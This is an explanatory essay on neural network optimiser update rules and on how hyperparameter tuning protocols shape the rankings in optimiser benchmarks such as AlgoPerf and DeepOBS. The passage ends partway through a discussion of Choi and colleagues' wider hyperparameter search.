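# Hyperparameter tuning as part of the training algorithm in benchmarks of neural network optimisers

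## Update rules, hyperparameters and how they are tuned

An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent and Adam are the best known, but there are many others. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 list of well over a hundred, most published in the preceding seven years and each with a paper reporting significant benefits. Nearly all of these methods have settings, called hyperparameters, that someone must choose before training begins. Good values differ from task to task and theory gives little help in finding them, so practitioners tune the hyperparameters by training the network several times with different values and keeping the best result.

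A benchmark of optimisers runs several methods on the same tasks and ranks them. Each method has hyperparameters, and the ranking can depend on how they were tuned. Understanding why requires some familiarity with the update rules.

### Training by gradient steps

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. A loss function measures how wrong its outputs are on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving every weight a small distance against its slope should lower the loss a little, and training repeats this step many times. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) used training runs of up to 750,000 steps.

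Calculating the gradient over a whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so each step uses a small random sample of examples, called a minibatch, to get a noisy estimate of the true gradient. The number of examples in a minibatch is the batch size, which ranged from 50 to 1,024 in the experiments of Choi and colleagues. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate but takes more computation per step. It also changes the best values of other settings. For example, *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) recommends a higher learning rate and a longer warm-up (explained below) when the batch size increases a lot.

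Write $\theta_t$ for the weights after step $t$ and $g_t$ for the minibatch gradient at that step. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, is then

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t .$$

An update rule is a formula that turns gradients into a change of the weights. In plain gradient descent, the rule has one hyperparameter, the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the length of the step relative to the gradient. Training is slow if $\eta$ is too small. If it is too large, the steps overshoot and the run can diverge, meaning that the loss grows without limit.

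Momentum adds a memory of earlier gradients:

$$m_t = \gamma\, m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, m_t .$$

The momentum coefficient $\gamma$, often 0.9, sets how slowly old gradients fade. With $\gamma = 0$ the rule is SGD. If the gradient stays at $g$ for many steps, $m_t$ grows towards $g/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten times the gradient for $\gamma = 0.9$. Momentum then moves the weights about ten times as far per step as SGD does at the same learning rate. A variant named after the mathematician Yurii Nesterov steps along $\gamma m_t + g_t$ instead of $m_t$, which gives the newest gradient extra weight.

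Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, gives every weight its own step size. It keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}) .$$

Both averages start at zero and so come out too small in the first steps. Adam corrects for this and then divides one by the square root of the other, separately for each weight:

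$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} .$$

Adam has four hyperparameters: the learning rate $\eta$, the decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ of the two averages, and $\epsilon$, a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. Kingma and Ba suggested 0.001, 0.9, 0.999 and $10^{-8}$, and many people never change the last three. But $\epsilon$ can matter more than it appears to, because when it is much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, the denominator is nearly the same for every weight and Adam behaves almost like momentum.

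The first step shows the effect of the division. If the first gradient for some weight is 0.02, then $m_1 = 0.002$ and $v_1 = 0.0000004$. The corrections bring these back to 0.02 and 0.0004, so the ratio $0.02/\sqrt{0.0004}$ is 1 and the weight moves by 0.001, the learning rate itself. If the gradient were 2, the weight would still move by 0.001, whereas SGD's step would be a hundred times larger. Kingma and Ba note that rescaling the gradients leaves the step unchanged, and that the learning rate roughly bounds how far any weight moves in one step.

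"Learning rate" refers to quite different quantities in SGD and Adam. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of a tuning guide, notes that good learning rates for Nesterov momentum and Adam typically differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Weight decay and the newer rules

Most training also includes some pressure towards small weights, which helps to stop a network from fitting the quirks of its training examples. The older way to apply it is to add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, known as L2 regularisation. Weight decay does it directly, by shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step. Under SGD the two amount to the same thing once $\lambda$ is rescaled by the learning rate. Under Adam they do not, as Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed. The penalty's gradient goes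 through Adam's division along with everything else, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. Their remedy, AdamW, takes the decay out of the division:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} .$$

The weight decay $\lambda$ is a fifth hyperparameter. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), which gives the rule in this form, people often set it to 0.01, and AdamW is now the default in many deep learning frameworks. Loshchilov and Hutter's original version does not multiply $\lambda$ by the base learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.001, a decay of 0.01 in the formula above corresponds to 0.00001 in theirs.

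AdamW also made tuning easier, which was part of its purpose. Loshchilov and Hutter trained an image classifier over a grid of learning rates and regularisation strengths. When SGD used the L2 penalty, the good settings lay along a diagonal, so changing only one value could make a good setting worse. Decoupled weight decay made the two values easier to tune separately, for both SGD and Adam. They also report a 15% relative improvement in Adam's test error.

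Three other update rules appear often in recent comparisons. NAdamW is AdamW with Nesterov's variant of momentum in the numerator. Shampoo (Gupta, Koren and Singer, 2018) treats a layer's weights as a matrix and multiplies the gradient on the left and right by matrices built from past gradients, whereas Adam rescales each entry separately. Muon replaces the momentum matrix with an approximation to the nearest matrix whose rows or columns are perpendicular and of unit length, which evens out the step size across directions.

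Muon applies only to the weight matrices of a network's hidden layers (*NorMuon*, 2025). In practice, AdamW handles the remaining weights, so a Muon run has two sets of hyperparameters. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) advise anyone switching from a tuned AdamW to retune Muon's learning rate and leave the AdamW settings unchanged. This saves work but relies on the earlier AdamW tuning.

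### Schedules

Few practitioners hold the learning rate constant. A schedule changes it during the run, usually downwards, so that training takes long steps early and short ones near the end. The rate may drop at fixed points, fall in a straight line, or follow a cosine curve, for which *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) gives the formula

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac12(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

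where $T$ is the planned number of steps. At the halfway point the rate is midway between its highest and lowest values. Many schedules begin with a warm-up, in which the rate climbs from near zero to its peak, because large steps can wreck a network that has barely started to learn.

Adam also benefits from a learning-rate schedule, even though it already adapts its steps. Loshchilov and Hutter compared three schedules for Adam on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled photographs, and a cosine schedule clearly outperformed both a constant rate and a rate with three drops.

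Learning rate schedules have their own hyperparameters. Choi and colleagues used a linear decay and tuned both how long it lasted and how far the rate fell. A schedule also depends on the planned length of the run. If a cosine run planned for 100,000 steps stops at step 50,000, the learning rate is still high, and the network will usually look worse than one from a run planned for 50,000 steps.

### Which error, and how much of it is luck

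A network can do very well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Researchers therefore split their data into three parts. They compute gradients only on the training set, use the validation set to choose between runs, and use the test set only for the final estimate of error on new examples. The test set has to be separate because the run that does best on the validation set, out of many, is partly the best by chance, so its validation error tends to underestimate its error on new examples.

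The choice between training loss and test error can decide which optimiser looks better. In one experiment by Dahl and colleagues, AdamW reached a lower training loss than Nesterov momentum on a CIFAR-10 image classifier but a higher test error, 4.07% against 3.76%. The benchmarking literature calls the combination of dataset, model, loss function and evaluation metric a workload, and results like this one depend on the workload as much as on the method.

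Luck also enters through the random seed, which fixes the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds give slightly different results. Dahl and colleagues took AdamW settings for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the large ImageNet photograph collection and retrained with 20 seeds. The best validation errors fell between 22.4% and 23.0%. Google's *Quasi-random search* puts the typical variation for the same model at about 0.1 points either way. An advantage of 0.1 points from one run of each method is therefore very weak evidence that one method is better.

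### A tuning run, step by step

Tuning starts with a search space, which specifies the hyperparameters to vary, the range of each, and the distribution from which to draw values. Other hyperparameters stay fixed, often at their defaults. A trial is one training run with one setting, and the tuning budget is the number of trials allowed.

Search ranges usually call for a logarithmic scale. For example, Choi and colleagues searched learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.1 for Adam on one CIFAR-10 workload. Sampling uniformly from that range would put about 90% of the trials above 0.01 and almost none below 0.0001, whereas sampling the exponent uniformly between −5 and −1 gives each factor of ten an equal share of the trials. For the momentum coefficient and the betas, Choi and colleagues put one minus the value on the log scale, because 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 average over roughly the last 10, 100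 and 1,000 gradients, and a linear scale would put the last two very close together.

Grid search chooses the settings to try by taking a few values of each hyperparameter and running every combination. Five values for each of Adam's four hyperparameters require 625 trials. A grid also wastes trials when only one or two hyperparameters matter much, as is common. For example, 25 trials on a five-by-five grid test only five learning rates. Random search draws each setting independently, so 25 trials test 25 learning rates, though by chance they may bunch together and leave gaps. Quasirandom search avoids the bunching by using a number sequence built to spread points evenly. One simple sequence begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, with each new point landing in one of the widest remaining gaps.

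More sophisticated methods, such as Bayesian optimisation, use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. Google's guide recommends quasirandom search over these methods for exploring a problem, partly because its trials do not depend on earlier results. A researcher can therefore pick the best trial by a different measure later without running anything again.

Each trial trains a network with one setting of the hyperparameters, and the researcher keeps the setting with the lowest validation error. If any of its values is at the edge of the range searched, better values may lie outside, so researchers usually widen the range and search again.

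For example, mapping the five quasirandom points above onto exponents between −5 and −1 gives five learning rates for Adam, with the other hyperparameters at their defaults. The errors are invented for illustration.

| Trial | Learning rate | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 0.01 | diverged | diverged |
| 4 | 0.000032 | 5.2% | 12.9% |
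| 5 | 0.0032 | 4.0% | 11.8% |

Trial 2 has the lowest validation error, so the researcher would measure and report its test error. If the researcher had chosen by training error, they would have picked trial 1. A sixth trial would use a value of about 0.00032, between those of the two best trials so far, and might do better than both.

Suppose a new optimiser reaches a validation error of 9.0% on the same workload after some tuning. That is 0.6 points lower than Adam's error at its default learning rate of 0.001, which is trial 1, but 0.6 points higher than Adam's error after five trials. The ranking changes even though both update rules stay the same, so a comparison of two tuned methods reflects how each was tuned as well as its update rule.

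## What exactly is being compared

In the example above, the new optimiser beat Adam at its default learning rate and lost to Adam after five trials. Depending on how "optimiser" is defined, these are either two measurements of the same new optimiser or measurements of two different ones. Researchers have used at least four definitions, which differ in how much they leave unspecified.

### Four definitions of an optimiser

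The simplest definition equates an optimiser with its update rule. Choi and colleagues write a general rule as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(H_t, \phi_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the history of weights, losses and gradients up to step $t$ and $\phi_t$ holds the hyperparameters at that step. If the optimiser is just $\mathcal{M}$, then Adam is Adam whether or not anyone tuned it.

Choi and colleagues define an optimiser more narrowly, by its "signature", meaning the name of the rule plus the list of hyperparameters left free. They do this because most practitioners tune some hyperparameters and leave the rest at their defaults, which limits the updates a search can reach. Under this definition, momentum with a free learning rate and a free coefficient $\gamma$ is a different optimiser from momentum with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.9, and Adam with $\epsilon$ tuned is different from Adam with $\epsilon$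 fixed at its default. This removes some apparent contradictions in the literature. If one study finds that Adam loses to momentum and another finds that it never does, both can be right if only the second tuned $\epsilon$.

A list of free hyperparameters doesn't show where good values lie. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2020) adds that information by defining an optimiser as an update rule paired with a probability distribution over its hyperparameters. Kingma and Ba, for example, advise that Adam's betas should be close to 1. That is useful to a person, but a program needs a distribution it can sample from. The paper's illustration is $\beta_1 = 1 - 10^{c}$, with $c$ drawn uniformly between −10 and −1. In the paper's experiments, the exponent was drawn from between −5 and −1, which makes a different optimiser by the paper's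 own definition.

Nobody had published such distributions for SGD or Adam, so the researchers had to estimate them. They ran a random search over wide ranges on each of their tasks, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result, and fitted a distribution to those. They argue that designers should in future supply the distribution with their optimiser.

Dahl and colleagues describe most training algorithms as templates that cannot be run until someone sets the hyperparameters or picks a procedure for finding them. They count that whole procedure, called the tuning protocol, as part of the algorithm. It includes the search space, the search method, the tuning budget, and the tuning goal, which is the quantity used to pick the best trial. By this definition, AdamW tuned with 20 trials and AdamW tuned with 100 trials from the same search space are different algorithms.

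| What defines the optimiser | What someone must still choose to get a result on a workload |
|---|---|
| The update rule | Which hyperparameters to tune, where and how to search, how many trials, how to pick the best |
| The rule and its free hyperparameters (Choi and colleagues) | Where and how to search, how many trials, how to pick the best |
| The rule and a distribution over its hyperparameters (Teja S and colleagues) | How many trials, how to pick the best |
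| The rule and its tuning protocol (Dahl and colleagues) | Nothing |

Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, includes a similar idea. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) calls an algorithm complete if the only input it needs is basic information about the task, such as the number of available actions. A method that needs a person to choose its learning rate is incomplete. It can be made complete by drawing the hyperparameters at random from a stated distribution and counting the bad draws as part of the method's performance, or by building a search into the algorithm. The problem is harder in reinforcement learning because, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the field has no general equivalent of choosing hyperparameters on a validation set.

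### The argument for including the protocol

The case for the broadest definition has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can run an update rule until its hyperparameters have values.
2. No single set of values works well on every workload.
3. Different ways of choosing the values give different results, and sometimes different winners.
4. A measured result therefore belongs to an update rule together with a way of choosing its hyperparameters.

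A computer cannot run SGD until the learning rate $\eta$ has a numerical value. A default value is also a choice, which somebody made after trying the method on some set of workloads.

The second premise is an empirical claim. If one setting did well everywhere, everybody could use it and the whole subject of tuning would disappear. Dahl and colleagues measured how far this is from being the case. Take a finite set $H$ of settings and train every workload with every setting for a fixed number of steps. Write $\mathrm{val}(w,h)$ for the validation error on workload $w$ with setting $h$, and $\mathrm{val}_H(w)$ for the lowest error that any setting in $H$ reaches on $w$. Then

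$$\varphi(h,H) = \max_w \left|\frac{\mathrm{val}(w,h)-\mathrm{val}_H(w)}{\mathrm{val}_H(w)}\right|, \qquad \Phi(H) = \min_{h\in H}\varphi(h,H).$$

The quantity $\varphi(h,H)$ is the worst relative loss on any workload from using the setting $h$ everywhere instead of tuning for each workload. $\Phi(H)$ is the smallest such loss for any $h$ in $H$, and it is zero only if one setting is the best on every workload.

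Suppose there are two workloads and three learning rates, with these invented errors:

| Learning rate | Error on workload A | Relative loss on A | Error on workload B | Relative loss on B | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12% | 0.20 | 20% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.003 | 11% | 0.10 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Here $\Phi(H)$ is 0.15, from a learning rate of 0.003, which is the best choice on neither workload.

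Dahl and colleagues computed $\Phi(H)$ for four update rules on eight workloads, including image classification, speech recognition and translation. For each rule, they drew 100 hyperparameter settings by quasirandom search. "Heavy ball" means ordinary momentum, not Nesterov's variant.

| Update rule | $\Phi(H)$ | Workload with the largest loss | Best error for that workload | Error with the shared setting |
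|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.169 | Vision Transformer on ImageNet | 22.5% | 26.3% |
| AdamW | 0.195 | Conformer speech recogniser | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.230 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Heavy-ball momentum | 0.239 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 22.5% | 27.9% |

Even the best shared hyperparameter setting for NAdamW raised the error on one workload by about 17%. On other workloads, sharing a setting made almost no difference. With its shared setting, AdamW did 0.3% worse on predicting ad clicks and 0.4% worse on reconstructing MRI scans.

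These values are not reliable to three decimal places. Each comes from one training run per setting and reflects only the worst workload. It also depends on which settings are in $H$. In the invented example, adding a fourth learning rate with errors of 8% and 40% would raise $\Phi(H)$ from 0.15 to 0.375, even with the first three unchanged. The values also depend on the metric. AdamW's compromise raised the ResNet-50 error by 16%, but the same change lowered accuracy by 5%.

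I would not read much into the gap between 0.230 and 0.239, then, but the premise itself looks safe.

ResNet-50's error rose by about five points under both kinds of momentum, far more than the 0.6-point spread between AdamW runs with different seeds. In a newer study, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on training speed. With one setting shared across nine workloads, NAdamW kept 65.5% of the average speed score it reached with separate settings, and Muon kept 47.0%.

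The data behind $\Phi(H)$ also support the third premise, that the way of choosing can change the winner. These are the four rules' validation errors for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Update rule | Best setting for this workload | Setting shared by all eight workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-ball momentum | 22.5% | 27.9% |
| Nesterov momentum | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| NAdamW | 22.7% | 26.1% |
| AdamW | 23.0% | 26.7% |

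With separate tuning, the two momentum methods match the Adam variants or do slightly better. With a shared setting, they are one to two points behind. The differences in the middle column are small enough to be due to chance, so the cautious reading is that sharing a setting turned a tie into a clear loss for the momentum methods. Choi and colleagues overturned published rankings by changing only which hyperparameters they searched.

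The conclusion depends on the claim that the tuning protocol can change which update rule wins. If changing the protocol shifted every rule's error by the same amount, the errors would depend on both the rule and the protocol, but the ranking could still depend on the rules alone.

Someone could accept all this and still use the word "optimiser" only for the update rule, treating the tuning protocol as a condition of the experiment, like the dataset. This would not change the results, but it would change who has to supply the protocol. If the protocol is part of the method, the method's designer must supply it. Otherwise that falls to whoever runs the comparison, who may know little about how to tune a rival's method.

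*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) is a benchmark of methods for training models that generate data by removing noise step by step. Every method had the same number of trials on a given dataset, and the plan was to widen the hyperparameter grid and search again whenever the best value lay on its edge. Ten of the selected values still lie on an edge. The reported results for Muon and another method, MARS-M, on a dataset of faces come from the original, narrower grid. These results describe the two methods as tuned on that grid, and a wider one might have improved them.

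Treating the tuning protocol as part of the optimiser can leave out the work that went into designing the protocol. Choi and colleagues admit that they could not quantify the effort behind their search spaces, because their first guesses drew on years of experience. Teja S and colleagues leave the computation needed to estimate their distributions out of the scores, arguing that others can reuse them. Dahl and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a researcher tries 1,000 methods on a few workloads and reports the one that worked "without much tuning", despite having done a great deal of unreported tuning. Dahl and colleagues propose testing methods on workloads that played no part in their design, since a method that still does well there has not been harmed by the hidden effort.

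### Batch size

It is not obvious whether the batch size belongs to the optimiser or the workload. Choi and colleagues treated it as part of the workload and used the same batch size for every optimiser on each workload. They list this as a limitation because earlier work had found that the gaps in training time between SGD and momentum, and between momentum and Adam, grow with the batch size. A ranking at one batch size may therefore not hold at another.

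AlgoPerf, the benchmark that Dahl and colleagues introduced, treats batch size as part of the optimiser. Entrants choose a batch size for each workload, and it is the only setting they may vary by hand between workloads. The benchmark allows this because all entries run on the same hardware, but methods differ in how much they keep in memory. Adam stores two running averages for every weight and momentum stores one, so a batch that fits in memory with momentum may not fit with Adam.

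Dahl and colleagues use the rule of thumb that anything that could apply to a generic workload is part of the training algorithm. Weight decay qualifies. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, does not, because deciding where to put it requires knowing the network's structure. AlgoPerf entrants may therefore adjust the strength of dropout in networks that already have it but may not add any.

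A benchmark could reasonably have chosen different conventions, but these affect how to read the results. For instance, when entrants choose their own batch sizes, two methods that take the same number of steps may have processed very different amounts of data.

### Schedules and the effect of the rule itself

Schedules are harder to place, because update rules contain schedules of their own. Agarwal, Anil and colleagues (2020) point out in *Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates* that a schedule is in principle a hyperparameter with $T$ dimensions, since a run of $T$ steps has $T$ learning rates. That space is too large to search, so researchers pick a family of schedules, such as cosine decay, and tune a few numbers within it, which makes the choice of family part of the protocol.

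But the update rule also changes the length of the steps during training. The clearest case is AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam that divides the gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. The sum can only grow, so the steps tend to shrink throughout the run, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ if the gradients stay about the same size. Step lengths can therefore change quite differently over a run under two update rules with the same cosine schedule.

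This lends weight to an objection to the whole argument. Science wants to know what an update rule does, and a score for a rule plus a protocol mixes the two together. Agarwal and colleagues designed an experiment to separate them, which they call grafting. At every step, two optimisers receive the same gradient and each proposes a change to the weights. The grafted step takes its length from one proposal, $\Delta_M$, and its direction from the other, $\Delta_D$:

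$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{\lVert \Delta_M\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_D\rVert}\,\Delta_D .$$

They applied this separately to each layer of ResNet-50 and trained it on ImageNet with every pairing of SGD, Adam and AdaGrad, all with momentum. They did no further tuning for the mixed pairs. The accuracies were:

| Step length from | Direction from SGD | Direction from Adam | Direction from AdaGrad |
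|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.4% | 72.8% | 73.7% |
| Adam | 74.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| AdaGrad | 65.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% |

AdaGrad by itself was ten points worse than SGD. AdaGrad's directions came within two points of SGD when combined with SGD's step lengths, while SGD's directions with AdaGrad's step lengths did as badly as AdaGrad itself. Most of the deficit therefore came from AdaGrad's built-in schedule, which an external schedule can correct. Agarwal and colleagues made AdaGrad competitive with the other two optimisers by multiplying its learning rate by a factor that rises linearly during training. On a translation task, however, AdaGrad's step lengths gave the best scores with all three optimisers' directions.

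The objection is right that a benchmark score cannot explain why a method won, while a controlled experiment sometimes can. This matters because anyone who saw only the ten-point gap might have given up on AdaGrad's update directions, even though there was nothing wrong with them.

The effect of a rule depends on what accompanies it, so it need not be a single number independent of the tuning. In the table, switching from SGD's directions to Adam's worsens the result by 2.6 points with SGD's step lengths, by 1.1 points with Adam's, and not at all with AdaGrad's. The relative merits of two drugs likewise depend on the doses.

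Google's tuning guide describes how to isolate the update rule in practice. In a comparison of Nesterov momentum with Adam, the choice of optimiser is the "scientific" hyperparameter, whose effect the researcher wants to measure. The learning rate, the momentum coefficient and the betas are usually "nuisance" hyperparameters, which the researcher must tune separately for each optimiser to make the comparison fair. Any hyperparameter that stays at one value is "fixed", and the conclusions may hold only for that value. The guide recommends one tuning study per optimiser, each with its own search space and trials. This is a sensible way to learn about the update rule, but each study is itself a tuning protocol, and a poor protocol would give the wrong answer.

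### An AdEMAMix entry that was really AdamW

AdEMAMix is a recent extension of AdamW. It adds a second running average of the gradients that decays much more slowly, so that old gradients keep some influence. The weight on this slow average and its decay rate both increase gradually over a warm-up period.

Kasimbeg and colleagues report 2026 AlgoPerf results for two AdEMAMix entries. Both were in the self-tuning category, which allows no outside tuning trials, so each entry had to use one configuration for all nine workloads. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher for entries that reach a target error quickly.

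One entry added a slow average to the ordinary one and warmed up the slow average's decay rate over 500,000 steps. The workloads' planned lengths were between about 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so the warm-up was less than a quarter complete even at the end of the longest, and the two decay rates stayed close. Two averages with the same decay rate are identical, so adding them only makes the step somewhat longer. The entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. It came second out of 13, with a score of 0.519.

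The other entry set the warm-up to 60% of each workload's planned length, so the slow average did take effect. It came twelfth, with a score of 0.246.

AdEMAMix came both second and twelfth, which is a contradiction if an optimiser is just an update rule. If the settings are part of the definition, the two results belong to different optimisers. Even with a complete description of the protocol, though, a casual reader would not have noticed that the optimiser in second place was effectively AdamW. Seeing this required comparing the warm-up with the length of the runs and working out what was left of the formula.

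Twelfth place is also weaker evidence against the slow average than it looks. On the language-modelling workload, the entry that used the slow average reached the target in 27% of the time allowed, while the entry that amounted to AdamW took 38%. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10% easier, the slow-average entry rose from twelfth to second and the AdamW entry fell from second to seventh. They attribute the slow-average entry's trouble partly to its seven hyperparameters, which make it hard to find one configuration that suits nine very different workloads.

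### Comparing each rule at its best

AdEMAMix could turn into AdamW because it contains AdamW as a special case, a relation Choi and colleagues call inclusion. One update rule includes another if some choice of its hyperparameters reproduces the other's steps, exactly or as closely as one likes. Momentum includes SGD, since setting $\gamma$ to zero gives SGD. Adam includes momentum, but matching momentum with learning rate $\eta$ requires a very large $\epsilon$ and a learning rate of about $\epsilon\eta/(1-\beta_1)$ once the early bias correction has faded. With $\epsilon = 1000$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this learning rate is 1,000, a million times Adam's default.

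Inclusions between update rules suggest comparing each rule at its best possible setting, which would avoid tuning protocols altogether. By that standard, Adam does at least as well as momentum on every workload because it includes momentum as a special case, so no experiment is needed to establish this.

There are good reasons to compare optimisers by their best achievable error. This error depends on the update rule, the workload and the length of training, not on how the hyperparameters were searched. The comparison also provides a check on published results, because an optimiser that does worse than its own special case has probably had too little tuning. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, with tens to hundreds of trials per workload, the more general rule never did worse than its special cases by more than the margin of error.

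Nobody can observe the best possible setting. A search finds only the best of the settings it tried, and the gap between that and the true best is unknown and may differ between update rules. Teja S and colleagues argue that comparing best achievable results in effect assumes an infinite tuning budget. They imagine two optimisers with one hyperparameter each. The first has the lower minimum error, but only in a narrow range of values, while the second is slightly worse at its best but good almost everywhere. If the narrow range covers 2% of the search space, five random trials have only about a one in ten chance of hitting it, so a user with five trials is better off with the second optimiser.

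Judging rules at their best also makes extra hyperparameters appear to have no downside. A rule that includes AdamW can never do worse than AdamW by this standard, however many hyperparameters it adds. AdEMAMix includes AdamW, yet the entry that really used it finished ten places below the one that amounted to AdamW. Inclusion gives no way to compare rules when neither contains the other, such as Adam and RMSProp, an earlier method that also divides by a running average of squared gradients.

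How much this matters depends on how often someone will train similar models. A laboratory that will train them hundreds of times can reuse the results of one long search, and may reasonably care most about the best achievable result. Someone who will train a new network once needs to know what ten trials are likely to find.

Researchers can get closer to the ideal by tuning more thoroughly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), a comparison of optimisers for language models, describes a search in three phases. The first adjusted one hyperparameter at a time, in fine steps, across several model sizes and amounts of data, to find which settings need to change with scale. The second refined those settings on mid-sized models and picked the most promising optimisers. The third fitted trends to the results and used them to predict good settings for a model with 1.2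 billion weights. This is far more thorough than most comparisons, but it still has limits. Adjusting one hyperparameter at a time can miss a good combination that requires changing two together, and the settings for the largest model were predicted rather than found by a search at that size.

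## The ranges searched

Extra trials will not find a hyperparameter's best value if that value lies outside the range searched, or if the hyperparameter is left at its default. Between 2017 and 2019, three groups of researchers reached different conclusions about whether Adam produces worse networks than SGD, largely because they had searched different ranges.

### Two studies that tuned the learning rate

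*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) compared SGD and heavy-ball momentum with AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam. The last three are called adaptive because they scale the step separately for each weight. The tasks were classifying CIFAR-10 images, predicting the next character in *War and Peace*, and parsing English sentences in two ways. SGD had the best result on held-out data on every task. On CIFAR-10 its test error was 7.65%, against 9.60% for RMSProp, the best adaptive method. Each figure is an average over five runs with a standard deviation below 0.2 points, so differences between random seeds cannot explain the gap.

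Wilson and colleagues tuned carefully by the standards of the time. For each method, they tried at least five learning rates and added more if the best was at either end of the range. They also tuned how the rate fell during training, although Dahl and colleagues' later summary of the dispute wrongly gives the impression that only a constant rate was tuned. Wilson and colleagues left everything else at its default, including Adam's betas and $\epsilon$, because the learning rate and its decay had mattered most in their experience. The defaults differed between software packages. RMSProp's decay rate, for instance, was 0.99 in one and 0.9 in another.

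Wilson and colleagues also constructed a classification problem in which SGD labels every new example correctly while the adaptive methods label every new example positive. Their analysis omits $\epsilon$, on the grounds that it only prevents division by zero.

Schneider, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *DeepOBS*, introduced a benchmark suite for optimisers and used it to compare SGD, momentum and Adam on eight problems. They tried 36 constant learning rates between 0.00001 and 100 for each method, then ran the best one with ten seeds. They fixed the momentum coefficient at 0.99 and left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults. No method won everywhere, as three of the problems show:

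| Problem | Measure | SGD | Momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 image classifier | Test accuracy | 57.06% | 60.33% | 56.15% |
| *War and Peace* language model | Test accuracy | 62.07% | 61.30% | 61.23% |
| Fashion-MNIST autoencoder | Test loss (lower is better) | 23.80 | 59.23 | 23.07 |

The loss of 59.23 in the last row comes from momentum with its coefficient held at 0.99. A full search over momentum's hyperparameters would have found a loss of about 23.80 or better, because momentum with a coefficient of zero is SGD.

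### The same experiments with a wider search

Choi and colleagues repeated some of these experiments, first with the original tuning and then with more hyperparameters tuned. For the CIFAR-10 comparison, they used Wilson and colleagues' code and network, a version of the image classifier VGG-16.

| Experiment | Result with the original tuning | Result with the wider search |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | RMSProp and Adam worse than SGD and momentum | All four nearly equal |
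| CNN on CIFAR-100 | Adam worse than momentum | Adam best, then momentum, then SGD |
| Language model on *War and Peace* | SGD slightly ahead of momentum and Adam | Adam best, then momentum, then SGD |

The first experiment kept the original schedule, which halved the learning rate every 25 passes through the data, and tuned only the learning rate, momentum's coefficient, and the $\epsilon$ of RMSProp and Adam. Choosing the ranges took 24 exploratory trials per optimiser, and 16 more were enough to remove the gap.

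They also found a second way to remove it. In their own code, they left $\epsilon$ and the other settings at the values Wilson and colleagues had used and tuned only a linear learning-rate schedule. All four optimisers again reached the same test error, within the margin of error. The change of code may have contributed, but Adam caught up without an unusual $\epsilon$.

The main study covered four other workloads, for a total of seven. It compared SGD, momentum, Nesterov momentum, RMSProp, Adam and NAdam, and tuned all of their hyperparameters, with a separate search space for each optimiser. The tuning budget was 50 or 100 trials, depending on the workload. Across all experiments, budgets ranged from 10 to 100 trials, and the VGG search used 16. To see how much the best result depended on chance, Choi and colleagues ran five times as many trials as the budget allowed and repeatedly drew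 random sets of 50 or 100 from them.

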